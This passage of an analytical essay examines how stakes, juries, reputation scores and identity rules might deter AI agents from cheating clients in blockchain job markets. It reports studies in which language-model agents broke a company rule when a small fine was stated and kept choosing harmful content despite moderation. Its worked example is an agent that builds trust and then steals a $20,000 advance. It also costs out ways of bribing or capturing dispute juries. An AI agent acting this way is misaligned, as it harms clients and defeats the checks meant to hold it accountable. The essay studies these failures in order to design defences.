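*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes a similar court for another blockchain, Solana, and works through a dispute over a $2,000 freelance job. The court draws three jurors from a pool of web developers and offers them $5 each. They submit sealed votes and then reveal them. If they split two to one, the majority jurors each earn $7 plus a share of the third juror's penalty, which is $200 if the jurors' collateral is in dollars. Either side can appeal to a panel of seven, then 15, then 31. Without an appeal, the case takes about four days and costs the person who files it $15. Nobody would pay that to dispute a $5 job, so an agent could cheat on small jobs with little risk to its stake.

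Larger panels help only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. The table uses Schuh's formula, which assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently.

| Chance that one juror is right | Panel of 3 is right | Panel of 31 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 99% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% |

The first row might describe a poor market plan, and the second a defect hidden well enough to fool most jurors. In the second case, appealing makes a correct ruling less likely. The 70% is only a guess at a typical juror's accuracy. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) assume the same figure for human auditors who check an AI model's reasoning, and 95% for language models. Jurors who all asked the same language model for help would share its mistakes, and a panel of 31 would then be little better than a panel of three.

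### What does a bribe cost?

A stake is no use if the operator can keep it by paying a smaller bribe. In Schuh's example, a cheating operator has to bribe two of the three jurors to win the first vote. Each would want at least the $5 fee plus the $200 penalty, so the total is about $410. If the client appeals every time, the operator has to bribe a majority on each of the four panels, which takes 30 jurors and $6,150.

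Suppose this court hears the case of the $20,000 job. The client paid in advance, and the operator staked $18,000, enough to deter the theft if proof is certain. But the operator can steal the money, spend $6,150 on bribes to keep its stake, and still come out $11,850 ahead. Because the court can be bribed, the $18,000 stake deters theft only as much as a $6,150 stake would, or a $410 stake if the client can't afford to appeal.

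Schuh therefore advises applications to bring only disputes worth less than the minimum cost of capturing the court. Raising the cost of the bribes to $18,000 would require each juror to risk about $595 instead of $200. Jurors lose a fifth of their minimum collateral for a wrong vote, so each would have to lock up almost $3,000. A market that raises agents' stakes for larger jobs therefore has to raise jurors' stakes too.

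A named evaluator may be cheaper to bribe than a jury. An evaluator that earns $50 a case and has posted no stake can lose only future fees. It could use a build-then-betray strategy itself, ruling honestly on many small cases and then selling its verdict on a large one.

Bribing a jury may also cost less than $6,150. A cheat can offer jurors the kind of bribe that Deb and colleagues describe for validators, which costs almost nothing if it works. Sealed votes don't prevent this, because a juror can hand over the secret that proves how it voted. The cheat can also pay the client not to appeal. A client who has lost the first round might accept a partial refund from the cheat, because going through all three appeals would mean putting up $545, some of it refundable, with no certainty of winning.

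Another route is to buy votes in advance. Schuh cites a case from March 2025 in which someone with about a quarter of the voting power in UMA changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket. UMA is a system whose token holders settle disputed facts. Drawing jurors at random reduces this danger. By Schuh's formula, someone with a quarter of the collateral in an Accord pool would control a panel of three about 16% of the time and a panel of 31 almost never. If an attacker held more than half of the collateral, larger panels would increase their chance of control.

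### False accusations

Clients can cheat as well. A client may claim that good work is worthless so that it can keep the work and get its money back. Under ERC-8183, a client that acts as its own evaluator doesn't have to convince anyone else.

A jury makes false claims harder to win but can still leave them profitable. Suppose the client has $20,000 in escrow, the agent has staked $16,000, and a panel of three gets 22% of cases wrong. A false claim wins the client an average of about $4,300 in refunds for a $15 fee. If the court also gives the client the stake, as AgentBond does with its bonds, the average gain is about $7,800. An honest agent facing such a claim loses the same amount on average, nearly four times its $2,000 profit, so its operator would do better to offer the client a large discount than to go before the jury. If slightly more than one client in four made such claims, honest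 agents would lose money overall.

HOT Protocol charges a fee to anyone who opens a dispute, and rewards successful accusers with a share of the slashed stake. A fee discourages people from filing hundreds of baseless claims, but a small one won't stop a client who could recover $20,000. A bond that the client forfeits if it loses the dispute is more effective. To deter a false claim before the panel above, the bond would have to be about $5,500 if the client stood to win only the refund, and $9,900 if it would receive the stake as well. The $16,000 matching bond in Tomašev and colleagues' framework would be more than enough. But a client who really had been cheated would have a 22% chance of losing that bond, and might decide not to open a dispute.

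With escrow, the refund already covers most of the client's loss, so there is little reason to give the client the stake too. Burning the stake, or using it to pay jurors, would still punish the operator without tempting the client to lie. Escrow therefore makes false claims easier to prevent than payment in advance, where the client needs the stake as compensation. In AgentChain, the winner of a dispute collects both sides' bonds, but false claims are less of a problem because the contract itself can check the disputed step.

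### Does the penalty influence the agent?

A stake can deter an agent from cheating against its operator's wishes only if the agent gives some weight to the operator's losses.

Some agents seem to weigh such losses, though this can make them less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when the instructions stated it as a command and mentioned no fine. It obeyed 34% of the time when they mentioned a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit, and always obeyed again when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, always obeyed with and without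 the small fine. Each of these figures comes from 25 runs or fewer.

Gemini seems to have treated the small fine as an acceptable cost of breaking the rule. An agent told that it has $1,000 at stake on a $20,000 job might treat its stake the same way. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions for models that behave this way. But in their experiment, breaking the rule saved the company money, so the results don't show whether an agent would refrain from a theft that its operator didn't want.

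Two other experiments give little reason to expect that penalties will restrain an agent. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had agents choose memes to post in a simulated market, where moderators removed some of the harmful ones. Agents kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate after a removal, though this may be partly because only agents that chose harmful memes could have one removed. In a variation with three models, agents advised a client instead of investing for themselves, and chose harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often on average. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a group. Letting players punish one another raises contributions among people, but it didn't among language models of any size tested.

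The stake is therefore more likely to work by giving the operator a reason to prevent theft. Suppose an operator sees a 1% chance that its agent will send a client's $20,000 somewhere the operator can't recover it. If the theft is certain to be proved, an $18,000 stake means an average loss of $180 for the operator, so it is worth spending up to $180 on checks that would prevent the theft. With a $1,000 stake, it is worth spending only up to $10.

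The checks can be fairly simple. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes OmniClaw, payment software in which the agent never holds the keys to the money. A separate program controlled by a person enforces spending limits and a list of approved recipients, and can stop payments in an emergency. An operator could use similar controls to prevent the agent from accessing a client's advance until the work is done.

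### Who should post the stake?

Most of the recent legal writing starts with the person or company that deploys the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says an AI agent "can owe nothing" because the law doesn't treat it as a person, so the duty has to fall on someone else. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs if it controls how the work is done. A company that can configure, restrict and shut down its agent would probably meet that test. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that a principal (the person an agent acts for) may be liable even when the agent departs from its instructions, and may separately be at fault for poor supervision.

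Legal writers disagree about liability for harm that nobody could predict. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that a test based on foreseeable consequences suits software this unpredictable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the same difficulty with suing an agent's user for negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues instead that agents have exceeded their instructions often enough that anyone who deploys one should expect it, so unpredictability is part of the risk and can't be a defence. This argument is more convincing for the $20,000 job, because an operator doesn't need to predict how its agent might cheat to see the danger in letting it hold that much money.

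A stake avoids much of this argument, because the operator can agree in advance to forfeit it whether or not the theft was foreseeable. It also protects the client from sharing the loss. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, three participants assigned 15% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the AI system. An AI system can't pay, so that share has to go to the deployer, the user or the victim. If a court left that share with the client in the running example, the client would lose $3,000.

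The developer may be at fault as well as the operator. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer remains responsible if its design kept the user from seeing what the agent's helpers were doing. An operator that lost its stake for this reason might try to recover the money from the developer, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds no established legal doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

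Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, object most strongly to holding only humans responsible. They compare this to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be held liable if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. An agent's owner may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find, and even a careful owner can't watch every decision. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AI systems run, with its own property that a court can take. The AI systems would avoid causing harm because they need money and computing power to pursue their goals. On this view, the stake should come from the corporation that the agent runs. Arbel and colleagues are arguing against the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and against Desai and Riedl, who would leave responsibility with people and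 the firms that deploy agents.

The proposal depends on agents protecting their assets, and the experiments above give only weak evidence that they do. It would also do little to stop an agent that expected to take one large payment and had no further use for the corporation. But the human owners would still lose money, so they would have a reason to supervise.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests making the human sponsor liable at first, with insurance and stakes gradually taking over as the market matures. The paper argues against permanent sponsor liability because sponsors would control their agents too tightly. But tight control seems desirable for an agent that handles $20,000 of a client's money.

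If small operators pool their stakes under Ruan and Zhang's more detailed plan, the agent that cheats bears most of the penalty and the other members bear the rest. The other members then depend on the pool's manager, who may admit agents carelessly.

The agent in the running example has about $100 in profit, so it can't fund an $18,000 stake. For now, a person or a company would have to post it.

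## Should a record earned in one context count in another?

Anyone who posts a stake for an agent, or lends it the money for one, has to judge how likely the agent is to lose the stake, usually from its record on other work. Suppose the 200 jobs at $5 were translations of product descriptions, and the $20,000 job is to write software for a warehouse. The client needs to know whether the agent can write the software, and whether it will do the work once it has the money. The translations are weak evidence on both points, for different reasons.

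An agent's ability depends mostly on the task. An agent that translates well may write bad code, whatever the price. But an agent that has written good warehouse software for $500 can probably write a larger version for a higher price.

Honesty depends mostly on how much the agent could take. If an operator has passed up many chances to steal $20,000 on translation projects, it has no obvious reason to steal the same amount on a software project. Passing up 200 chances to steal $5 shows much less about whether it would steal $20,000.

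The payment terms of the old jobs also matter. If clients paid through escrow, the agent never held their money, so even 200 jobs at $20,000 each would mainly show that it can do the work.

| What changes | Is the old record still evidence of ability? | Is it still evidence of honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Only where the skills overlap | Mostly |
| Value of the job | Mostly, if the work is similar | Very little, if the new job is much larger |
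| Payment in advance instead of escrow | Yes | Very little |
| Owner of the identity | Yes, if the software stays the same | No |
| Model or prompt | Not until someone tests it again | Only if the operator makes the decision to cheat |

These answers follow from how the fraud works. None of the agent proposals discussed below measures how well a record in one field predicts behaviour in another.

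### Why let a record carry over?

If records never carried over, an agent with years of good translations would start with no record when it first offered to summarise contracts. It would face the poor treatment given to newcomers, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues, and clients would lose useful information about it.

On today's registries, an agent can lose its record when it moves to another blockchain, even if nothing else changes. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, counts about 200,000 agents on more than 23 blockchains and about 194,000 ratings, each tied to the blockchain where the client left it. The proposer's own agent has three identities, each with a separate score. Carrying a record over is easy to justify here, because the owner, the software and the work can all be the same.

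An agent that uses one identity in many places also has more to lose. Suppose an agent does steady bookkeeping on one marketplace, where it could gain only $1,000 by cheating and expects $15,000 of future income. A second marketplace offers it the $20,000 job, where it would gain an extra $18,000 by stealing and expects $3,000 of future income. If cheating is certain to be proved and the marketplaces share no information, the agent needs to post no stake on the first and $15,000 on the second.

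If a theft on either marketplace would end the agent's business on both, the operator would gain $19,000 by cheating on both at once but lose $18,000 of future income, so a stake of $1,000 is enough. The $14,000 saving is the amount by which the agent's future income from bookkeeping exceeds what it could steal there.

Sharing information between two equally tempting marketplaces doesn't reduce the total stake needed. An agent with a $20,000 job and $3,000 of future income on each could gain $36,000 by stealing on both and would lose $6,000 of future income, so it would need a total stake of $30,000, the same as $15,000 on each. Sharing also helps only if the bookkeeping clients would stop hiring the agent. In both calculations, the deterrent comes from news of the theft reaching other clients, which works even if good ratings aren't shared.

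### Cheap trust from another field

If good ratings in one context count in another, an operator can build its record wherever that is cheapest. In *ReputationPro*, Zhang and colleagues call this context imbalance, and treat value imbalance as one form of it. They report that after several frauds on Alibaba, the Chinese trading site, buyers were told to check whether a product fell into the categories a supplier usually sold.

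TAP's combined score shows how this could happen with agents. Its formula, on a scale from 0 to 10,000, is roughly

score = 7,000 × (average / 100) × (0.5 + 0.05 × log₂ n) + 500 × c − penalties

where n is the number of ratings and c is the number of blockchains they come from. The term in the second bracket can't exceed 1, and the bonus for blockchains stops at 2,000.

The proposal gives the example of an investment fund that accepts only agents with a score of at least 7,000. If the agent in the running example did all 200 translations on one blockchain, it would score about 6,700 and the fund would reject it. If it did 50 on each of four blockchains, it would score about 8,200 and the fund would accept it, even though it would still have earned only $1,000 in total and never managed anyone's investments.

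TAP also publishes a separate score for each blockchain, for clients that want more detail. But two jobs on the same blockchain may have nothing else in common, so a client can't tell from these scores which ratings are for investment work.

### Looking up similar jobs

ReputationPro lets a buyer ask about past sales that resemble the next one. For each sale, the marketplace stores the product, its place in a catalogue, the price, the date and the buyer's rating. It uses these to calculate three averages:

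- **Product:** the seller's ratings for the exact product the buyer wants.
- **Category:** its ratings for a wider group of products, within a price range and period that the buyer chooses.
- **Price:** its ratings for anything sold in a similar price range during the chosen period.

Suppose a buyer wants a Canon EOS 6D camera for about $1,600. They might start with the seller's ratings for that model, then look at the seller's ratings for Canon cameras of the same type priced between $1,000 and $2,000 over the last three months. If there are too few ratings, the buyer can widen the search to all cameras of that type, then to all digital cameras. This helps when a product is so new that the seller has hardly sold any.

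A client could search in the same way for warehouse software, then business software, then any software, at prices between $10,000 and $30,000. The agent in the running example would have no ratings in that price range for any kind of work.

The category average, across a wide price range, is the better guide to an agent's ability. The price average is the better guide to its honesty, because it includes every kind of work in which the agent could have taken a similar amount by cheating. A client that always filtered by both category and price would discard useful evidence.

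Narrow searches also make a good record easier to fake. If an agent has no other sales in a group, one fake $20,000 software job with a perfect rating gives it an average of 100. An operator that pays its own agent through a second identity loses little more than the transaction fees, and can reuse the $20,000 for the next fake job. Context-specific scores therefore need both a minimum amount of evidence and a check on who the clients were.

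Zhang and colleagues tested whether a marketplace could answer these searches quickly. They took the sales of two busy eBay sellers, who had about 12,000 and 4,000 transactions in 90 days, and expanded them into a year of data with ten times the daily volume. Their new index cut the average search time by 12% to 67% compared with three earlier methods. Another version, which grouped ratings older than 90 days by week, used about 38% less storage on average. They cite their own earlier work for the claim that context-specific scores identify risky sales better than a single score.

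Another way to deal with missing evidence is to infer it from similar sellers. Zhang and colleagues describe a model called IHRTM, which sorted 47 sellers into four groups and 630 items into 40, then estimated how trustworthy each group of sellers was for each group of items. This could give an honest newcomer to a field some credit. But all the sellers in a group get the same estimate, and the model sorts them partly by feedback score and percentage of positive ratings. An agent in its build phase looks like an honest seller on both measures, so it would get an honest seller's score for work it has never done.

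### Tags or credentials?

ERC-8004 has a simpler way to separate contexts, since its summary function can filter ratings by two optional tags. The tags can separate types of task only if clients use the same words for them. A search for "translation" would miss a rating tagged "translate".

Most of the standard's suggested tags name measurements rather than types of work. In SATI's list, "tradingYield" comes with a second tag for the period, such as a week or a month, so a client that follows this example has no tag left for the type of work. The draft on Ethereum's standards site lets the optional file behind a rating include the skill and task, but the summary function doesn't read that file.

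Tomašev and colleagues propose a portfolio of signed credentials instead of a single score. A client could, for example, search for agents whose credential for translating legal documents comes from an issuer it trusts. They define reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes job.

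In their framework, a client that accepts an agent's work also signs a receipt naming the agent, the task, the date and the specification. The table compares that receipt with a tagged rating and a ReputationPro sale.

| | ERC-8004 rating | Signed receipt | ReputationPro sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Only if the client adds it | Yes | Yes, from the catalogue |
| Price | Only through an optional proof of payment | Only if the specification includes it | Yes |
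| Model version | Only in the optional file | Only if the specification includes it | No |
| Failed jobs | Yes, if the client leaves a rating | No | Yes, if the buyer leaves a rating |

The receipt describes the work better than a tag does, but it exists only for work the client accepted. An agent with 200 receipts and one theft could show a new client the receipts without revealing the theft. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a permanent ledger of successes and failures, and a client would need to check that ledger as well as the receipts.

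Against build-then-betray strategies, the most useful additions to the receipt would be the price and the largest amount the agent held before finishing the work. Clients that want to keep their prices private could give a range. A credential for legal translation may be good evidence that the agent can translate a contract, but without this information it doesn't show how the agent behaves when it holds $20,000.

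### What if only bad news travels?

Under an asymmetric rule, misconduct counts against an agent everywhere, while success counts only in similar contexts. An agent that stole on one marketplace would then lose its business on the others, but 200 translations wouldn't help it win a software job.

TAP comes close to following the first half of this rule. Its penalties stay with an agent's central identity even if the operator unlinks the blockchain where the misconduct happened, while good ratings count only while the link is active. But TAP doesn't follow the second half, because it lets success on one blockchain count on all of them.

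An agent's record should also count misconduct separately from ratings. If a translation client averages one proven software theft with the agent's 200 good translation ratings, the average is still 99.5. TAP instead subtracts penalties from the final score, and a single penalty can be large enough to reduce the score to zero.

Malicious complaints do more damage when a record counts in every field. Suppose an agent expects $2,000 of future income in each of five fields. A false complaint can cost it $2,000 if it counts in only one field, but $10,000 if it counts in all five. Tomašev and colleagues warn of clients who try to drive a competitor out of the market by ordering real jobs from it and falsely reporting that it failed. A dishonest client could also threaten to complain unless the agent paid it.

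ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to a rating, such as an agent's proof that it gave a refund. A careful reader would see the response, but the summary function would still average in the original score.

Complaints should therefore count outside their own field only after someone has upheld them. Even then, a three-person jury might get 22% of cases wrong, as in the earlier example, so a false complaint would cost this agent about $2,200 on average. If a rival stood to gain $5,000 from the agent's exclusion, it would take a bond of about $1,400 to make a false complaint not worth the risk.

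The ruling also has to distinguish cheating from poor work. Bad code is no evidence that an agent translates badly, so an honest failure at coding shouldn't count against the agent in other fields. But if the jury can't tell which it was and treats the case as an honest failure, a careful cheat can easily limit the damage to its record to one field.

A permanent mark would be especially hard on busy agents. If one job in 10,000 ends in a wrongful ruling, an agent with 200 jobs has a 2% chance of at least one, and an agent with 50,000 jobs has a 99% chance. Excluding every agent with a mark would eventually remove nearly all the busy ones. Clients could instead weight proven thefts by price, as in the weighted average described earlier, so a few wrongful rulings would matter little.

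**Identity reset** is a harder problem. If a proven theft makes an identity useless everywhere, an operator that wants to stay in business has more reason to replace it.

A record is more expensive to replace if good ratings count only in similar contexts. An operator that loses $1,000 of income while rebuilding its record in one field would lose $5,000 rebuilding in five. If good ratings carried over, it could rebuild in one field for $1,000 and regain access to all five. Without a stake, neither amount would deter an $18,000 theft.

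The operator can avoid most of this by registering a separate identity for each field from the start. Its good ratings wouldn't have carried over anyway, so it gives up nothing, and a theft in one field won't affect its business in the others. A strict asymmetric rule therefore gives even honest operators a reason to split their identities, which removes the larger loss meant to deter theft.

A registry can't easily link an operator's separate identities. An ERC-8004 registration file may list an agent's other registrations, but TAP points out that the operator writes this list and other contracts can't verify it. An operator that has cheated under one identity can leave that identity off the list.

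Operators therefore need some reward for linking their identities. TAP rewards them with the 500 points for each blockchain, but those points also got the translation agent into the investment fund. A safer reward would help an agent find its first small jobs in a new field without raising the largest payment it can hold there.

Operators may be able to escape even TAP's penalties. TAP attaches the penalties to a central identity derived from the operator's account, while the good ratings stay on the ordinary registries. After a penalty, an operator might unlink those registry identities, transfer them to a new wallet, and link them to a new central identity. TAP allows only one central identity to claim a registry identity at a time, but the proposal describes no rule against another claiming it after the first unlinks it.

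### When someone else takes over the identity

A sale can change who controls an agent without changing its ratings. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* explains that the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because some transfers are legitimate, as when a team hands over an agent or a company buys one with its history. The new owner can replace the file that gives the agent's name, description and services. Earlier addresses for that file stay in the blockchain's log, so a client can see whether the description changed soon after a sale.

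A buyer who plans to cheat may be willing to pay more for an identity with a good record than an honest buyer would. An honest buyer who expects the identity to bring in $3,000 of future income won't pay more than that. A buyer who expects to steal $20,000 with it could pay $15,000 and still come out $5,000 ahead. Identities with good records would then tend to go to the people most likely to misuse them.

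When judging an agent's honesty, clients could ignore ratings from before its identity was last sold, which would make sold identities less valuable. Transfers are public, so software can find the date of the sale. But the registry's summary function filters by client and tag, not by date, so another service would have to summarize the later ratings. The older ratings could still count as evidence of ability if the agent's own software hadn't changed.

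TAP doesn't allow its central identities to be sold, because a buyer would inherit trust it hadn't earned. This stops honest owners from selling, but a dishonest owner could still sell the private key that controls the account. The seller might keep a copy, but that might not matter to a buyer who needed the identity for only one job. TAP also accepts accounts that several people control jointly, and those people can often be replaced without transferring the identity.

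Ethereum's *ERC-8217* would make agent identities easier to transfer. It proposes linking an agent's registration to another token, the master NFT, so that whoever buys it also gets the agent's identity. A client looking for a change of ownership might then have to check the history of both tokens.

### When the operator changes the model

An agent's owner can replace its model or prompt without a sale, and the change may leave no public trace. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise a contract's clauses on which party covers which losses. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses the parties, and it returns a confident, well-organised summary that is wrong. An agent that earned its ratings with a better model could make the same mistake the day after switching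 to a model like this one.

Mittal proposes that a change of model should cancel the earlier evidence and force new checks. Each agent would publish a more precise claim than it does now. For example, it might state that version 3.2's summaries are right about 91% of the time on a named test, that accuracy falls for documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), and that the claim is valid for 30 days. Clients could check the claim with tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on a signed, repeatable test by a third party. Baxi's test-based budgets, discussed earlier, also lapse when the model changes.

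Good results are evidence of a particular model's ability, so they should expire when the operator replaces that model. Proven misconduct, such as theft, should stay on the operator's record. Otherwise, an operator could cheat, announce a new version and start again under the same name.

Cancelling an agent's good results after every change would also hurt honest agents. An agent that does 50 jobs a month and changes its model every three months would never have more than 150 jobs on its record. Its operator might delay a useful update or not disclose it. A client could instead give the old results less weight until the new version had passed some tests, then restore part of the lost weight.

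Tests are less useful for checking honesty than competence. A client can check whether an agent summarises a contract correctly for a few dollars, but can only find out whether it would steal $20,000 by putting $20,000 within its reach. Mittal argues that false claims stop paying when the cost of passing tests and losing future business exceeds the one-time gain. A job worth 4,000 times as much raises the gain without making the tests any harder to pass.

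Expiring a record when an agent changes also depends on someone noticing the change. In Mittal's description of an open agent network, clients can't see which model an agent uses. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread notes that the standard has no way to verify that a running agent follows its published description. An operator whose good record would expire with a new version has a reason not to announce one.

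Trusted hardware could detect some of these changes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that clients use it to confirm that an agent is running the correct, unmodified code before they send the agent sensitive data. A receipt could include a fingerprint of that code, so later clients could check whether the same program had done the earlier jobs. But many agents call a model on another company's servers. That company could replace the model without changing the agent's code or its fingerprint, and even the agent's operator might not know.
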